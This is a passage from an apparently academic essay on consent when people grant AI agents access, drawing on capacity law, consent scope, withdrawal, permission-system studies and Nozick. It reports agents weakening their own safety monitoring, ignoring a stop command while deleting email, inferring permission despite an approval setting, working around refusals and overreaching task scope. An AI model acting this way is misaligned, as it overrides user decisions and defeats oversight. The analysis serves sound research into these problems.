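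The researchers set the cut-offs to mark unusually low scores, so these figures don't show how many patients were legally incompetent. The figures also probably understate the problem, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study.

People understood more when the researchers went through the information again, one paragraph at a time. Average scores rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10 for patients with schizophrenia and from 6.1 to 8.4 for healthy participants. Repetition may explain part of the gain, but a poor first answer still doesn't prove that someone can't understand.

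Grisso and Appelbaum also point out that doctors mostly question a patient's capacity when the patient refuses treatment. Only about 7 percent of psychiatric inpatients refuse, so most patients with impaired abilities say yes and nobody checks their capacity. Providers are likely to miss impaired users in the same way, because a user who clicks "Allow" has given them what they asked for.

### When the other side's knowledge matters

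Contract law has to protect people who lack capacity without being unfair to those who deal with them in good faith. It balances these aims differently for children, people who are mentally ill and people who are drunk.

Children get the most protection. In England, a contract for necessary goods binds someone under 18, but most other contracts bind only the adult unless the child confirms them after turning 18. This holds whether or not the adult knew the child's age, and McKendrick notes that courts have released children from contracts even when they had lied about their age. Getting money back is harder than getting out of the contract, since the child may have to show that she received nothing for what she paid.

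When one party to a contract is mentally ill, English law gives the other party more protection. In *Hart v O'Connor* (1985), the Privy Council upheld a sale of farmland by an 83-year-old man of unsound mind because the buyer didn't know about his condition.

American courts usually treat contracts made by people who lacked mental capacity as voidable. *Hernandez v. Banks* (2013), decided by the District of Columbia Court of Appeals, concerned Patricia Speleos, who was 84 the year she signed away seven properties worth over half a million dollars for $41,000. A judge undid those deals. She had also leased a house to a couple for $500 a month, and a later owner tried to remove them by arguing that the lease was void from the start. The appeals court rejected this argument because the right to cancel exists to protect the person who lacked capacity, and neither she nor anyone acting for her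 had used it.

The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, which the court adopted, distinguishes two kinds of impairment. If mental illness left a person unable to understand the deal, she can cancel it even if the other side had no idea, though she may lose this right if the terms were fair and undoing the deal would now be unjust. If she understood the deal but her illness left her unable to act reasonably, she can cancel only if the other side had reason to know of her condition.

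The New York Court of Appeals (1969) relied on a draft of that rule in the case of Grace Ortelere, a 60-year-old teacher on leave for mental illness. She sent the pension system eight precise questions about her options, and three days later chose a pension that paid more while she lived but left nothing to her husband. She died within two months. The majority held that the choice could be undone because of her psychosis, even if she fully understood it, since the system knew or should have known that she was ill. The court ordered a new trial. A dissenting judge thought she chose that pension because the couple needed the extra $75 a month, and feared that the new rule would make many contracts insecure.

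According to Story's *A Treatise On The Law Of Contracts*, courts once excused a drunk person from a contract only if the other party had deliberately got them drunk. Courts later became more lenient, but RVCC's textbook reports that they still dislike the intoxication defence. If the person was only partly drunk, they consider whether the other party caused it and whether the exchange was fair.

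The provider of an AI agent may be in a worse legal position than the man who bought the farmland, because a stranger can honestly miss the signs of dementia in one meeting, while an agent may have months of conversations in which the user asks the same question every day. It is unclear whether courts would treat those records as giving the provider reason to know of the user's condition, but a company that uses them to personalise its service can hardly say that it had no access to them.

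### Do riskier decisions require more ability?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock think a decision should require more ability when a mistake could do more harm. On their view, a patient may be competent to accept a safe, life-saving treatment but not to refuse it.

Critics reply that a person's abilities don't change with the stakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a cooking student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. She is no worse a cook when her place at chef school depends on the omelette. Charles Culver and Bernard Gert add that one point of finding a patient competent is to let him decide either way. If the answer that doctors consider dangerous requires a higher standard of competence, doctors can overrule patients who disagree with them and accept the consent of equally confused patients who agree. In the past, doctors often treated a refusal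 as a sign of incapacity.

Defenders of a higher standard for riskier choices answer that we assess capacity only because we want to protect people as well as leave them free. When one choice is much more dangerous for a patient, it makes sense to give protection more weight. The higher standard must still concern how she decides, so a patient who meets it may refuse treatment for reasons her doctor finds foolish.

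The defenders' position is easier to accept for AI agents, because granting access is usually more dangerous than refusing it. A provider that demands more ability from people who grant access gives up something it wants, so it is less tempted to abuse the rule. It can also honour nearly every refusal without asking about capacity. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Informed Consent* makes a similar point about medicine, where a person's refusal of a bodily intervention often counts even if they couldn't validly consent to it. The critics' worry still applies to someone with a mild impairment who relies on an AI agent to pay his bills. If the provider wrongly decides that he can't grant access to his account, he loses some independence.

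### A child, a man with dementia and a man with delusions

Suppose an eleven-year-old tells an AI agent to buy game currency with the card saved on the family tablet. She may understand a five-dollar purchase, but she lacks the authority to make it because the card belongs to her mother. Much the same thing happened on Facebook. *Minors' Suit Over Facebook Credits Survives in Part* (2012), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a boy whose mother let him spend $20 on a game and who ran up several hundred. According to Courthouse News' *Child Class Certified Against Facebook*, he said he hadn't known the site would store her card details. The judge let children sue as a group but turned down their claims for restitution, and the case later settled.

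California lets minors cancel most contracts and treats a few kinds as void, including any "delegation of power". If an AI agent is only a tool, as the Ninth Circuit held in Perplexity's case, a child who sends one shopping has not delegated power to it, and her purchase is more likely to be voidable than void. Cancelling can be slow. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound To Arbitration* (2025) reports that a child who cancelled "all contracts" with a game company had to argue about their validity before an arbitrator instead of a judge. It would be better for the AI agent to ask the cardholder, who can set a limit, before it buys anything.

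Suppose an 81-year-old man with moderate dementia is asked to connect his bank account to an AI agent. He may be competent to let the agent read his statements and remind him about bills, but not to let it move his savings. The provider should explain each permission separately, in plain words, at a time of day when he is alert, and ask him to say what the agent will be able to do. If he can explain it and wants it, his permission can be valid even if he later forgets the conversation. But he can't monitor a connection he has forgotten, so the provider should start with the smallest permission that meets his needs.

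The hardest of the three users to assess is a man who believes his bank statements contain messages about an invention only he can build. For weeks, a chatbot has told him he is right. He then gives the same company's AI agent access to his savings account and a rented server so it can order parts and run calculations. He knows what the AI agent will do, and his plan follows from his belief. But he seems to lack appreciation, because he can't recognize that the messages aren't there.

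His case resembles Ortelere's and an earlier New York case, *Faber v. Sweet Style*. LexPlug's *Faber v. Sweet Style Mfg. Corp* explains that the court undid a contract because grandiose plans and unusual spending showed that psychosis had driven it. This man's provider has the whole conversation, so it has far more reason to know of his condition than most sellers do. Its chatbot also strengthened the delusion, which makes the company uncomfortably similar to someone who buys a man drinks and then offers him a contract.

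A chatbot can mislead someone who has capacity. A healthy person who believes its flattering account of her business plan has made a mistake that better information could correct, so her case belongs with deception. Testing for the four abilities may fail to identify some people who can't decide well. In one small study, ten young women with anorexia scored about as well as healthy people on a test of capacity, although most meant to keep losing weight and some valued thinness above life. Many people think such patients can't really decide about treatment, but philosophers haven't found a good way to explain why without also condemning values that are merely unusual.

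### What an AI agent should do when it notices

An AI agent that refused to go on whenever it suspected incapacity would often be wrong. In the MacArthur study, 4 percent of healthy people fell below a cut-off. A screen with that rate would flag 40,000 per million healthy users, and guesses based on someone's typing would probably be less accurate than an interview. Old age and spelling mistakes are poor evidence of incapacity, and the AI agent shouldn't announce a diagnosis or call the user's relatives on suspicion alone.

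The response should therefore start with steps that do little harm if the suspicion is mistaken. The AI agent can explain the request again in smaller pieces, ask for less access, or suggest that the user wait a day and talk to someone they trust. If the signs are strong and the access could cost the user their savings, the agent should not accept the permission, and a trained person at the provider should review the case. The agent should also stop agreeing with the man with the invention. The provider shouldn't leave the final judgment to the AI agent requesting the access, for the same reason we wouldn't let a salesman certify his own customers as competent.

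Someone else can sometimes consent in the user's place. A daughter with power of attorney, a document that lets her manage her father's affairs, can connect his account to an AI system if the document covers it. Derby City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lists two duties for professionals who decide for a person without capacity: they must act in the person's best interests and choose the least restrictive option. By that standard, the daughter shouldn't give the system full access to the account to save herself time if it only needs to pay the gas bill.

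Her father's wishes still count after he has lost capacity. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska argues that many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still value things, even though they can no longer work out how to pursue them. If he loves sending his grandchildren presents, his daughter might let the AI agent buy small ones. If the thought of a machine reading his statements always upsets him, she should normally leave the agent disconnected.

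### Requests from a system far more capable than any human

Everyone discussed so far can turn to a more capable person for help, but it might seem that nobody could help with a request from an AI system far more capable than any human. A person is competent to make a decision only if they can understand its foreseeable consequences. No human could follow such a system's plans well enough to know what it would do with, say, a data centre. So, the argument goes, no human is competent to grant it one, just as a toddler isn't competent to sell a house.

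Capacity depends on the decision, so everyone might lack it for one extraordinary decision, even if any good account of capacity must count most adults as competent most of the time. And if the capacity required rises with the risk, a large enough risk might require more than anyone has.

A better reply to the argument is that lacking information is different from lacking the ability to decide. Plato thought that the sick should submit to physicians, and citizens to those able to govern. In modern medicine, though, a patient can overrule a whole team of experts, even if she couldn't perform the operation or follow the research behind it. She needs to know what they propose, what might go wrong and what else she could do. She can understand this if someone explains it, whereas a person with advanced dementia couldn't, however good the explanation. English law draws the line in a similar place.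 A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain prevents her from deciding, and a healthy adult doesn't have one merely because an AI system is more intelligent than she is.

The system's provider could tell people much of what they wouldn't otherwise know about the system's request. Other facts, such as how the system would behave with ten times the computing power, may be unknown to everyone. A competent adult can still decide under that uncertainty, as volunteers in drug trials do.

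This reply doesn't answer the whole argument. A patient can believe her surgeon partly because other surgeons could catch him in a lie. If no human could check the AI system's explanation, the accountant might understand every word without being able to tell whether it was true, and asking the same system to explain further wouldn't help. Some consequences might also be impossible to explain in terms any human could follow, in which case everyone really would lack the ability to understand them.

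She could still validly let the system read one folder or spend fifty dollars, as long as people could confirm that those limits would hold whatever the system planned. Her permission for it to run the firm's servers as it saw fit would be much less clearly valid, because she wouldn't know even roughly what she was permitting.

It would be dangerous to say that no one is competent to grant access. When a patient lacks capacity, someone more capable decides for her. If all humans lacked the capacity to judge an AI system's request for access, the only more capable decision-maker would be the system itself. But people who can't judge a request can still recognise this and refuse it.

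## How far does permission reach, and when does it end?

Suppose the accountant understands what she is being asked, nobody has misled or pressured her, and she tells the AI agent to "handle the office inbox". Her permission is valid, but it isn't clear what she has permitted. The agent might sort the mail, answer it, delete old messages or buy a service that a client recommended. She also hasn't said when it should stop.

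### What fixes the scope

The scope of a permission is the acts, purposes and period it covers. Anyone who goes outside it acts without consent, even if the result is good. In *Mohr v. Williams* (1905), a patient agreed to an operation on her right ear. Once she was unconscious, the surgeon decided that her left ear was worse and operated on that one instead. The Minnesota Supreme Court treated this as battery, although he had operated skilfully. An AI agent that does something useful but unrequested may also be acting without consent.

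Mohr's agreement was specific enough to settle her case, but permission to "handle the office inbox" is vague. Philosophers disagree about whether the scope of such a permission depends on what the giver intended, what her words mean, or what the recipient could reasonably take her to mean. Dougherty defends a version of the last view in *The Scope of Consent* (2021). He argues that people use consent to justify their behaviour to each other, so its scope depends on evidence about how to interpret what the giver did.

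A dispute over blood samples shows that a consent form can be worded more broadly than what people say they agreed to. In the early 1990s, researchers from Arizona State University collected blood from members of the Havasupai Tribe, which had high rates of diabetes. The consent form mentioned "behavioral/medical disorders", but members said they had agreed only to diabetes research. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migrations. The university's governing board settled in 2010, paying 41 members $700,000 and returning the samples, so no court ruled on how far the consent reached.

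If intention determines the scope of permission, the members permitted only diabetes research. If the form's wording determines it, they also permitted research on schizophrenia, though hardly on migration. On an evidence-based view, the form is one piece of evidence about what they permitted, and so is the fact that people gave blood because of diabetes. This view seems best. If scope depended on an intention nobody could detect, recipients would do wrong even when they were careful, and relying on the wording alone rewards people for drafting vague forms.

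For the inbox, the evidence includes the accountant's job, her earlier messages and the way offices normally treat mail. It supports answering a client who asks when an invoice is due, but not deleting old correspondence or signing a contract. The provider wrote the permission prompt, and courts often read an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it. The same rule makes sense here because the provider could easily have made the prompt clearer.

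OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

Routine instructions are very poor evidence of permission to weaken a safeguard. Asking an AI agent to do a job permits the ordinary steps of that job, but not switching off monitoring, which people install in case the agent misreads what they want. If the agent could remove the monitoring based on its own reading of an instruction, the monitoring would not protect people when that reading was wrong. An AI agent should therefore need explicit permission to change the controls on itself, even when they slow the work down.

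### "Handle my inbox" as broad consent

Tissue banks have a similar problem, because they store samples for studies that nobody has designed yet. They use several kinds of consent:

- specific consent: the donor agrees to one study, and researchers must ask again before the next;
- broad consent: the donor agrees to a range of future studies within stated limits;
- blanket consent: the donor agrees to any future research;
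- dynamic consent: the donor uses a website or app to follow new studies and change her choices over time.

Specific consent for an inbox would mean a permission prompt for every message, leading to approval fatigue, but blanket consent permits too much. In *Asistentes y agentes de IA*, a guide for people who use AI assistants, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) warns that telling an AI agent to "review my mail and take care of everything" amounts to giving it carte blanche. The accountant's instruction was nearly the same. The AEPD advises people to set limits as well, including what the agent must not do, whom it may write to, how much it may spend and when it must stop and ask.

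That advice is close to broad consent, which seems the best fit. The accountant could let the AI agent answer routine questions and send reminders to existing clients, but forbid it to delete anything or write to Hartley. She can foresee the kinds of messages it will send, even if not each one.

Broad consent needs review as well as limits. In *Broad Consent for Research With Biological Samples* (2015), Grady and colleagues describe it as an initial agreement combined with a process for reviewing later studies and, where feasible, continuing contact with donors. An ethics committee can tell a researcher that a new study goes beyond what donors accepted. In the inbox, the AI agent usually judges for itself whether the next message falls within the limits, though a second AI system from the same provider may check it. The firm's owner could provide some independent review by reading a log of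 what the agent sent each day.

Dynamic consent could cover cases the limits don't settle. But a donor might hear about a few new studies a year, while an AI agent managing an inbox could have dozens of questions a day. Dynamic consent would work here only if the agent limited its questions to unusual cases.

### Open gates and exceeded permissions

The law has two ways of deciding whether someone with permission to enter has gone too far. Ordinary trespass law looks at what the permission covered. In *Food Lion*, the supermarket had let the reporters in, but they lost over their secret filming because the permission didn't cover it.

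In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered the case of a police sergeant in Georgia who had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was allowed to use for his work. Six of the nine justices held that he had not exceeded his authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Their test was whether the gates were "up or down", meaning whether he could enter that part of the system at all. Because he could, his corrupt purpose did not matter under this statute. Justice Thomas dissented, comparing him to a valet who may park a customer's car but not take it for a joyride.

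The majority had a good reason to read the act narrowly. It is a criminal law, and under the government's reading, an employee might commit a crime by sending personal email from a computer her employer reserved for business. The ruling doesn't show that Van Buren had permission for what he did, since his department had forbidden personal use of the database.

Software mostly records what an AI agent can access, not what the person agreed to let it do. If an accountant connects only her Invoices folder and the agent finds a way into the rest of her mailbox, it has bypassed a technical restriction. But suppose she connects the whole mailbox so that the agent can handle invoices, and it reads a colleague's letter about his divorce. She never agreed to that, but the software has no record of the limit.

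Programmers already run into this problem. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* gave an AI agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another found that an AI agent with full permission sometimes created extra files and edited a project's introductory page. Neither agent had necessarily broken a technical limit. In a follow-up survey of 107 practitioners, 81.3 percent said they were more likely to grant a permission with clear bounds, and 67.3 percent said they were less likely to grant one that didn't fit the task. These answers suggest that people give permission for a task, even though the software often stores it as permission to use a tool.

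### Do people's own rules hold an AI agent to its task?

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (August 2026), Ting Yan found that standing permissions people wrote in their own words before the AI agent started did worse than asking them about every action.

Yan analysed answers from 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Each supervised an AI agent through a simulated day of email, an airport trip and tidying up afterwards. The agent attempted 18 actions. The task required 11, and the other 7 were overreach, meaning they went beyond what the user had asked for.

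Participants worked under one of three designs. In one, 34 people approved or refused every action. In another, an AI model had already reviewed the actions, letting 8 through and sending 10, including all 7 overreach actions, to the participant. The remaining 35 people first chose a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and reading private information. Five actions fell outside these four kinds and ran automatically.

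People who approved every action blocked 59.6 percent of the overreach, compared with 53.9 percent for people with automated review and about 40 percent for people with their own rules. After adjustment, people with their own rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (95 percent confidence interval, 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than people with automated review, but that gap was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. Participants allowed nearly all of the required actions under every design, so the stricter groups weren't just refusing everything.

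Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for only 10. An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the AI agent is about to act, and at that point people often said yes. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead under this design, participants had approved 133 themselves, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

The table shows how often people approved each overreach action when a prompt appeared.

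| Overreach action | Every action needs approval | Automated review first | Own rule says "ask" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 21% | 30% | 48% |
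| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

The last column leaves out people whose rules had already decided the outcome, and those who chose "never" would probably have refused. This omission can't explain the whole difference, because even with the automatic outcomes counted, about 60 percent of all overreach went ahead under people's own rules, compared with 40 percent when they approved each action. Perhaps people who had just written rules already felt protected by them. The experiment can't show whether they did, because Yan didn't collect participants' reasons.

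It is also unclear how much of the approved overreach was unwanted. Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, but a user can add to the task. Someone who accepts $12 travel insurance may want it, in which case her approval widens the scope to include the purchase. Other approvals are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day, participants had said what they wanted for two examples of each kind of action. They later approved 24 of the 56 overreach actions that came up for someone who had answered "never" for that same action. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons, but it is at least as likely that many approved without much thought, as people tend to do with prompts.

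The study has several weaknesses. It covered one scripted day with no real money or mail at stake. Yan also added people to the group with rules after random assignment had ended, though the gap was slightly larger, at 25.0 points, among those assigned at random. The four categories were also very broad, so "never spend money" would have blocked the trip's required purchases as well as the lounge pass, and "never" rules did block 11 required actions. But every attempt to read private information was overreach, so "never" would have blocked no required actions in that category, and 23 of 35 participants still chose "ask".

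People felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a provider can't use customers' satisfaction with a permission system as evidence that the system keeps an AI agent within what they permitted.

### Narrower permissions

If broad categories are part of the problem, narrower rules might help. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) describes ConLeash, a program that sits between an AI agent and its tools. When the agent tries to email a brochure, the user can allow future emails with files from one folder to one recipient, instead of all future emails.

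The method gives a fairly exact meaning to "within the scope". An AI model first describes each action by four features:

φ = ⟨*l*ᵢ, *l*ₒ, τ, *E*⟩

Here *l*ᵢ is where the data comes from, *l*ₒ is where it goes, τ is how sensitive it is, and *E* is the set of effects, such as reading or deleting. The possible values of each feature are ordered from narrower to wider. Approval of φ′ covers a new action φ if φ is no wider than φ′ on any of the four features, which Li and colleagues write as φ ⊑ φ′. ConLeash also checks the specific folder or recipient if the user named one. It prompts the user about anything wider. If the accountant has let the AI agent send invoices to clients, sending the same invoices to an outside conversion service is wider on *l*ₒ, so ConLeash prompts her again.

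Sixteen people tried ConLeash and an ordinary prompt that offered "Allow", "Deny" and "Always Allow". They gave lasting permission in 46.3 percent of decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the ordinary prompt, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. Each lasting permission given through ConLeash had a boundary, so the higher rate isn't the bad sign it would normally be. ConLeash also enforced 45 of the 48 limits that participants wrote in their own words, but it couldn't interpret some vague ones, such as "don't touch my photos".

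Li and colleagues then replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. They counted 291 actions that went beyond what the developer had permitted, of which ConLeash caught 278. An "Always Allow" setting caught none, because it checks only which tool the AI agent is using. Claude Code's auto mode caught 6. In one session, an AI agent working on one project deleted a folder in another, and auto mode allowed the deletion as an ordinary file operation. Auto mode looks for actions that are dangerous in themselves, so this didn't test what it was built to do. The researchers also counted violations using their own definition of a boundary, which favours ConLeash because they designed it around that definition. The developers might have welcomed some of the 291 actions.

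Narrow permissions lose much of their value if software widens them based on a user's habits. Suppose the accountant approves forty emails in a row, and the system then starts sending them without asking. Her approvals are weak evidence that she would permit the next email, because she may have clicked without much thought. People in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar prompts because they were tired or late, and a third of those surveyed had become less careful over time. The provider could instead show her the pattern and ask whether she wants a rule for those recipients.

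Refusals, like permissions, have a scope. One of the developers refused several requests while an AI agent was fixing a fault. The agent then stopped asking and continued another way, and he couldn't tell whether this respected his refusals. If the accountant refuses access to a colleague's mailbox because the mail is private, an AI agent that reads the same messages in a backup goes against her decision. If she refused only because the mailbox was slow to load, using the backup might be fine. When the agent can't tell which she meant, it should assume she refused to let it read the mail by any route, since she can easily correct it if that was too strict.

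### Writing an end into the permission

Computer scientists have tried to represent consent so that software can track it. In *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, Singh (2022) observed that AI systems used consent without any way to reason about it. He listed criteria for valid consent, such as free will, mental capacity, attention and honesty, but none of them concerns how long consent lasts.

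A later model does include its duration. Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, record each consent as five items: ⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩. The giver *G* permits the receiver *R* to take an action *t* for a stated goal *g*, under a set of agreed rules *N*. Normally the rules include an authorisation for the action and a commitment by the receiver to pursue the goal. The authorisation holds under a condition

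*c* = *c*₁ ∧ ¬*c*₂

which means that the starting condition *c*₁ is true and the expiry condition *c*₂ is not. For the accountant, *c*₁ might be that an invoice is overdue, and *c*₂ that the firm has closed its books for the quarter.

This record includes the goal of the access, which permission to open the messages doesn't specify by itself. If the provider reads the invoices to find sales leads, it isn't pursuing the stated goal, even though it is opening the same messages. The model also distinguishes four ways a consent can end: the parties can honour it or violate it, someone can withdraw, or it can expire unused.

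Apeiron and colleagues hold that consent doesn't end just because time passes. A parent who lends a child the car and then falls asleep is still consenting. That is right for one evening, but it works less well for a mailbox connection that the accountant made in March and has forgotten by November. Her instruction was to get the books ready for the end of a quarter, so her permission is best read as ending with that job, even though the connection still works. An expiry date would remove the doubt, but ConLeash can't yet represent a limit as simple as "allow for today".

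The Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) also advises against giving AI agents permanent permissions unless such a permission is really necessary and the user understands how far it reaches. Its guide, which Europa Press reported on 27 October in *AEPD insta a no dar autorizaciones permanentes a agentes de IA* (2026), tells people to review what they have connected from time to time and disconnect what they don't use.

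### Withdrawal

People can usually withdraw consent before the job is done. Under Article 7(3) of the GDPR, a person who consented to the use of her data may withdraw at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as consenting was. The European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines give the example of a festival that collects consent with a click on a website but makes people phone a call centre during business hours to withdraw it. The festival breaks the rule even though the call is free.

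Some AI agents fell well short of that standard in 2026. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposed permission systems and five commercial AI agents in *How Agents Ask for Permission*. Only six of the proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and two of those allowed it only between sessions. Another two adjusted their rules to fit users' choices but gave users no way to prevent or reverse the changes.

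The commercial products were generally better at this, with exceptions. When Michael and Roesner tested Claude Cowork in May and June, a user could let it read or delete files in a folder but could not revoke that access within the app. New sessions started without the permission, but reopened ones kept it. As far as they could tell, the only ways to revoke it permanently were through the computer's operating system, if it had suitable controls, or by uninstalling the app. They weren't assessing compliance with the GDPR, whose rule applies only where a company relies on consent to use personal data. Still, the rule exists to prevent this kind of imbalance, where granting access takes one click but ending it can mean uninstalling the app.

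The same review found that the Claude chatbot sometimes created an email draft without asking, even with the "Needs approval" setting switched on. When questioned, it said it had inferred permission from the user's request. Even if that inference was correct, a user who has asked for prompts has said how she wants to give permission, and she can't withdraw permission she doesn't know the agent has inferred.

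Telling an AI agent to stop withdraws consent but may not end its access. Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an AI agent to confirm before acting. It started deleting messages from her real inbox and didn't stop when she told it to. Once she objected, it had no permission to continue, but it still had access to the inbox. Hennis (2026) reports in *AI Agents Need Keys, Not Blank Cheques* that the Spanish authority advises people to learn how to halt an AI agent and revoke its access before they need to. The provider should make sure both work without the agent's cooperation.

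Stopping immediately can occasionally do more harm than continuing briefly. A patient who withdraws consent halfway through an operation still needs the surgeon to close the wound. Similarly, an AI agent moving client files between servers when its permission is withdrawn may need to finish copying the current file or restore the old one. At that point, the agent has permission only to make things safe.

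### What withdrawal can't undo

Under the GDPR, withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier uses of the data unlawful. The person can ask the company to erase her data, and the company must comply if it has no other legal ground for keeping it. The company must also tell anyone it has passed the data to about the erasure, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

In practice, copies are hard to trace. The AEPD says that deleting a chat, deleting a memory and disconnecting an app have different effects, and that asking the AI agent to forget something isn't a reliable way to delete it. If the AI agent entered the accountant's details on a booking site, she has to ask that site to erase them. If she let the provider use her data to develop AI models, it may be difficult to remove later.

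Tissue banks tell participants in advance what withdrawal can achieve. UK Biobank, which holds health data and samples from about half a million people, lets participants end contact only, end both contact and access to their medical records, or end all further use of their data. Even the last option can't remove someone's data from completed research. An AI provider could be equally frank when it asks for access to a mailbox, because a reasonable person would want to know which parts of her decision she can reverse.

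Similar rules apply to spending. If the AI agent bought a year's subscription on Tuesday, within its permission, and the accountant withdraws that permission on Wednesday, the firm still owes for the year unless the seller's terms let it cancel. If the agent places another order on Thursday, a seller who reasonably believed it was still buying for the firm may be able to enforce that order too, much as suppliers may rely on a former employee's apparent authority until they hear that she has left. The accountant should therefore tell regular suppliers about the withdrawal, or have the bank block the card.

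She also needs to know what the AI agent set up while it had access. After she removes the AI agent's login, a rented server keeps costing money, and a rule that forwards invoices to another address keeps running. When she withdraws her permission, everything that depended on it should end, except what she decides to keep, so the provider needs a list of everything the AI agent created.

### Does permission survive a model update?

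The accountant may also find that the AI agent has changed since she gave it permission. Providers often replace the AI model behind a product without renaming the product. Apeiron and colleagues treat consent as specific to one receiver, action, goal and set of rules, and hold that changing any of these creates a new consent. Every update therefore cancels every permission if the receiver is the AI model, but permission might continue through any number of updates if the receiver is the provider, which stays the same.

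Neither result seems right for every update. When a firm lets a cleaning company into its office, the company can usually send a different cleaner, because few clients care who does the work. Consent to surgery is narrower, because patients choose a surgeon for his skill and judgment. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient had agreed to an operation by one surgeon, but two of that surgeon's colleagues performed it. The Supreme Court of New Jersey held that a surgeon who operates without the patient's consent commits battery, even if the patient had agreed to surgery by another doctor in the same practice.

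An AI agent that only sorts mail into folders is more like the cleaner, while one that decides what to write to clients is closer to the surgeon. The accountant may have trusted the second kind because it handled the last quarter well, but that record is weaker evidence about a new AI model. She needn't approve every update, but her permission shouldn't carry over if the new version can do things the old one couldn't, sends data somewhere new or makes noticeably different mistakes. The AEPD advises users to check their connections again when an AI assistant gains new functions. Its guidance for organisations, *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), lists tight control over updates among its measures.

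An update can also widen a permission whose wording stays the same. Suppose the accountant let last year's AI agent "use the cloud account as needed", when it could only store and convert documents there. If its successor can rent a hundred servers and write its own programs to run on them, the same words now cover far more than she had in mind. On an evidence-based view, the scope is still roughly what it was when she agreed, since the provider knew what the AI agent could do then and had no reason to think she meant more. The provider has to ask her again before going further, or ask the firm's owner if she never had the authority to permit the wider use.

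## Can valid consent justify any transfer of power to AI systems?

Suppose a million firms like the accountant's connect AI agents to their accounts, and every permission is valid. Each owner knew what the agent could do, nobody lied to them or pressured them, and any owner can disconnect the agent at any time. Together, the owners have put an enormous amount of money and information under the control of AI systems. It may seem that nobody can complain, since everyone agreed to what they gave up.

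### Nozick's basketball player

The philosopher Robert Nozick made the best-known argument of this kind in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asks readers to imagine a society that shares out wealth in whatever way they consider just. Wilt Chamberlain, a basketball star, then signs a contract that gives him 25 cents from every ticket to his home games. A million people gladly pay to watch him, and he ends the season with $250,000, far more than anyone else has. Nozick thinks the new distribution must also be just, because the fans were entitled to their money and chose to spend it this way. He holds more generally that if people start from a just distribution and change it only by just steps, the result is also just.

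If a million people may each give Chamberlain a quarter, it seems they may each give an AI system a budget, a folder of documents and authority to place orders. A program can't legally own any of this, but the argument works just as well for control, and it doesn't limit how much control one system can accumulate.

Nozick accepted that free choices could concentrate power as well as money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* describes how he thought private protection firms could grow into a near-monopoly. A large firm can settle disputes among its own clients more cheaply than disputes with a rival's, so each new client makes it more attractive to the next. AI agents could follow the same pattern. If an office can settle invoices faster with clients who use the same AI provider, everyone has a reason to choose the biggest provider.

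The argument requires real consent. Nozick wrote that "tacit consent isn't worth the paper it's not written on", so a user's silence after a default setting changes wouldn't count as a just step. But we are assuming that all million owners said yes and meant it.

### Cohen's reply

In *Robert Nozick and Wilt Chamberlain* (1995), the Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen tries to refute Nozick's argument. Cohen argues that a fan who willingly pays 25 cents to see Chamberlain play is thinking about the game, and may not be willing for him to end up with all those quarters. Large holdings bring power over other people, which is one reason to limit them, and she might have kept her quarter if she had considered that power.

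Cohen also disputes Nozick's claim that the deal leaves everyone else's share alone. What a person can do with her money depends partly on how much other people have, so those who stayed at home, and children not yet born, may have an interest in stopping the deal. The blog post *Inequality, Freedom, and Power* (2005) adds that the fans may face a collective action problem. Each might prefer an equal society to a season of basketball, but see no point in staying away unless enough others do too.

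A defender of Nozick could answer the first objection with better disclosure. If owners don't foresee the combined effect of their choices, the provider can tell them how many other firms have connected. The defender could reply to the second objection that we often affect third parties without wronging them. A new café may ruin the old one across the street, but the old café's owner had no right to her customers' business.

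The café answer works for ordinary competition, but Nozick didn't think it worked everywhere. He held that nobody may buy up all the drinkable water in the world, and that someone who owns the only water-hole left in a desert may not charge whatever he likes. These limits come from the "Lockean proviso", a condition Nozick adapted from John Locke that roughly forbids acquiring things in a way that leaves others worse off. Nozick believed that free markets wouldn't breach it.

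*Locke + Nozick = Locke* (2016), on the academic blog Crooked Timber, argues that Nozick must have been comparing markets with a lawless state without property, rather than with people's present situation. Almost anything is better than that lawless state. A woman with a cheap and excellent AI bookkeeper is better off than she would be there, however little say she has left in how her society works, so the proviso protects her from thirst but not from losing her influence.

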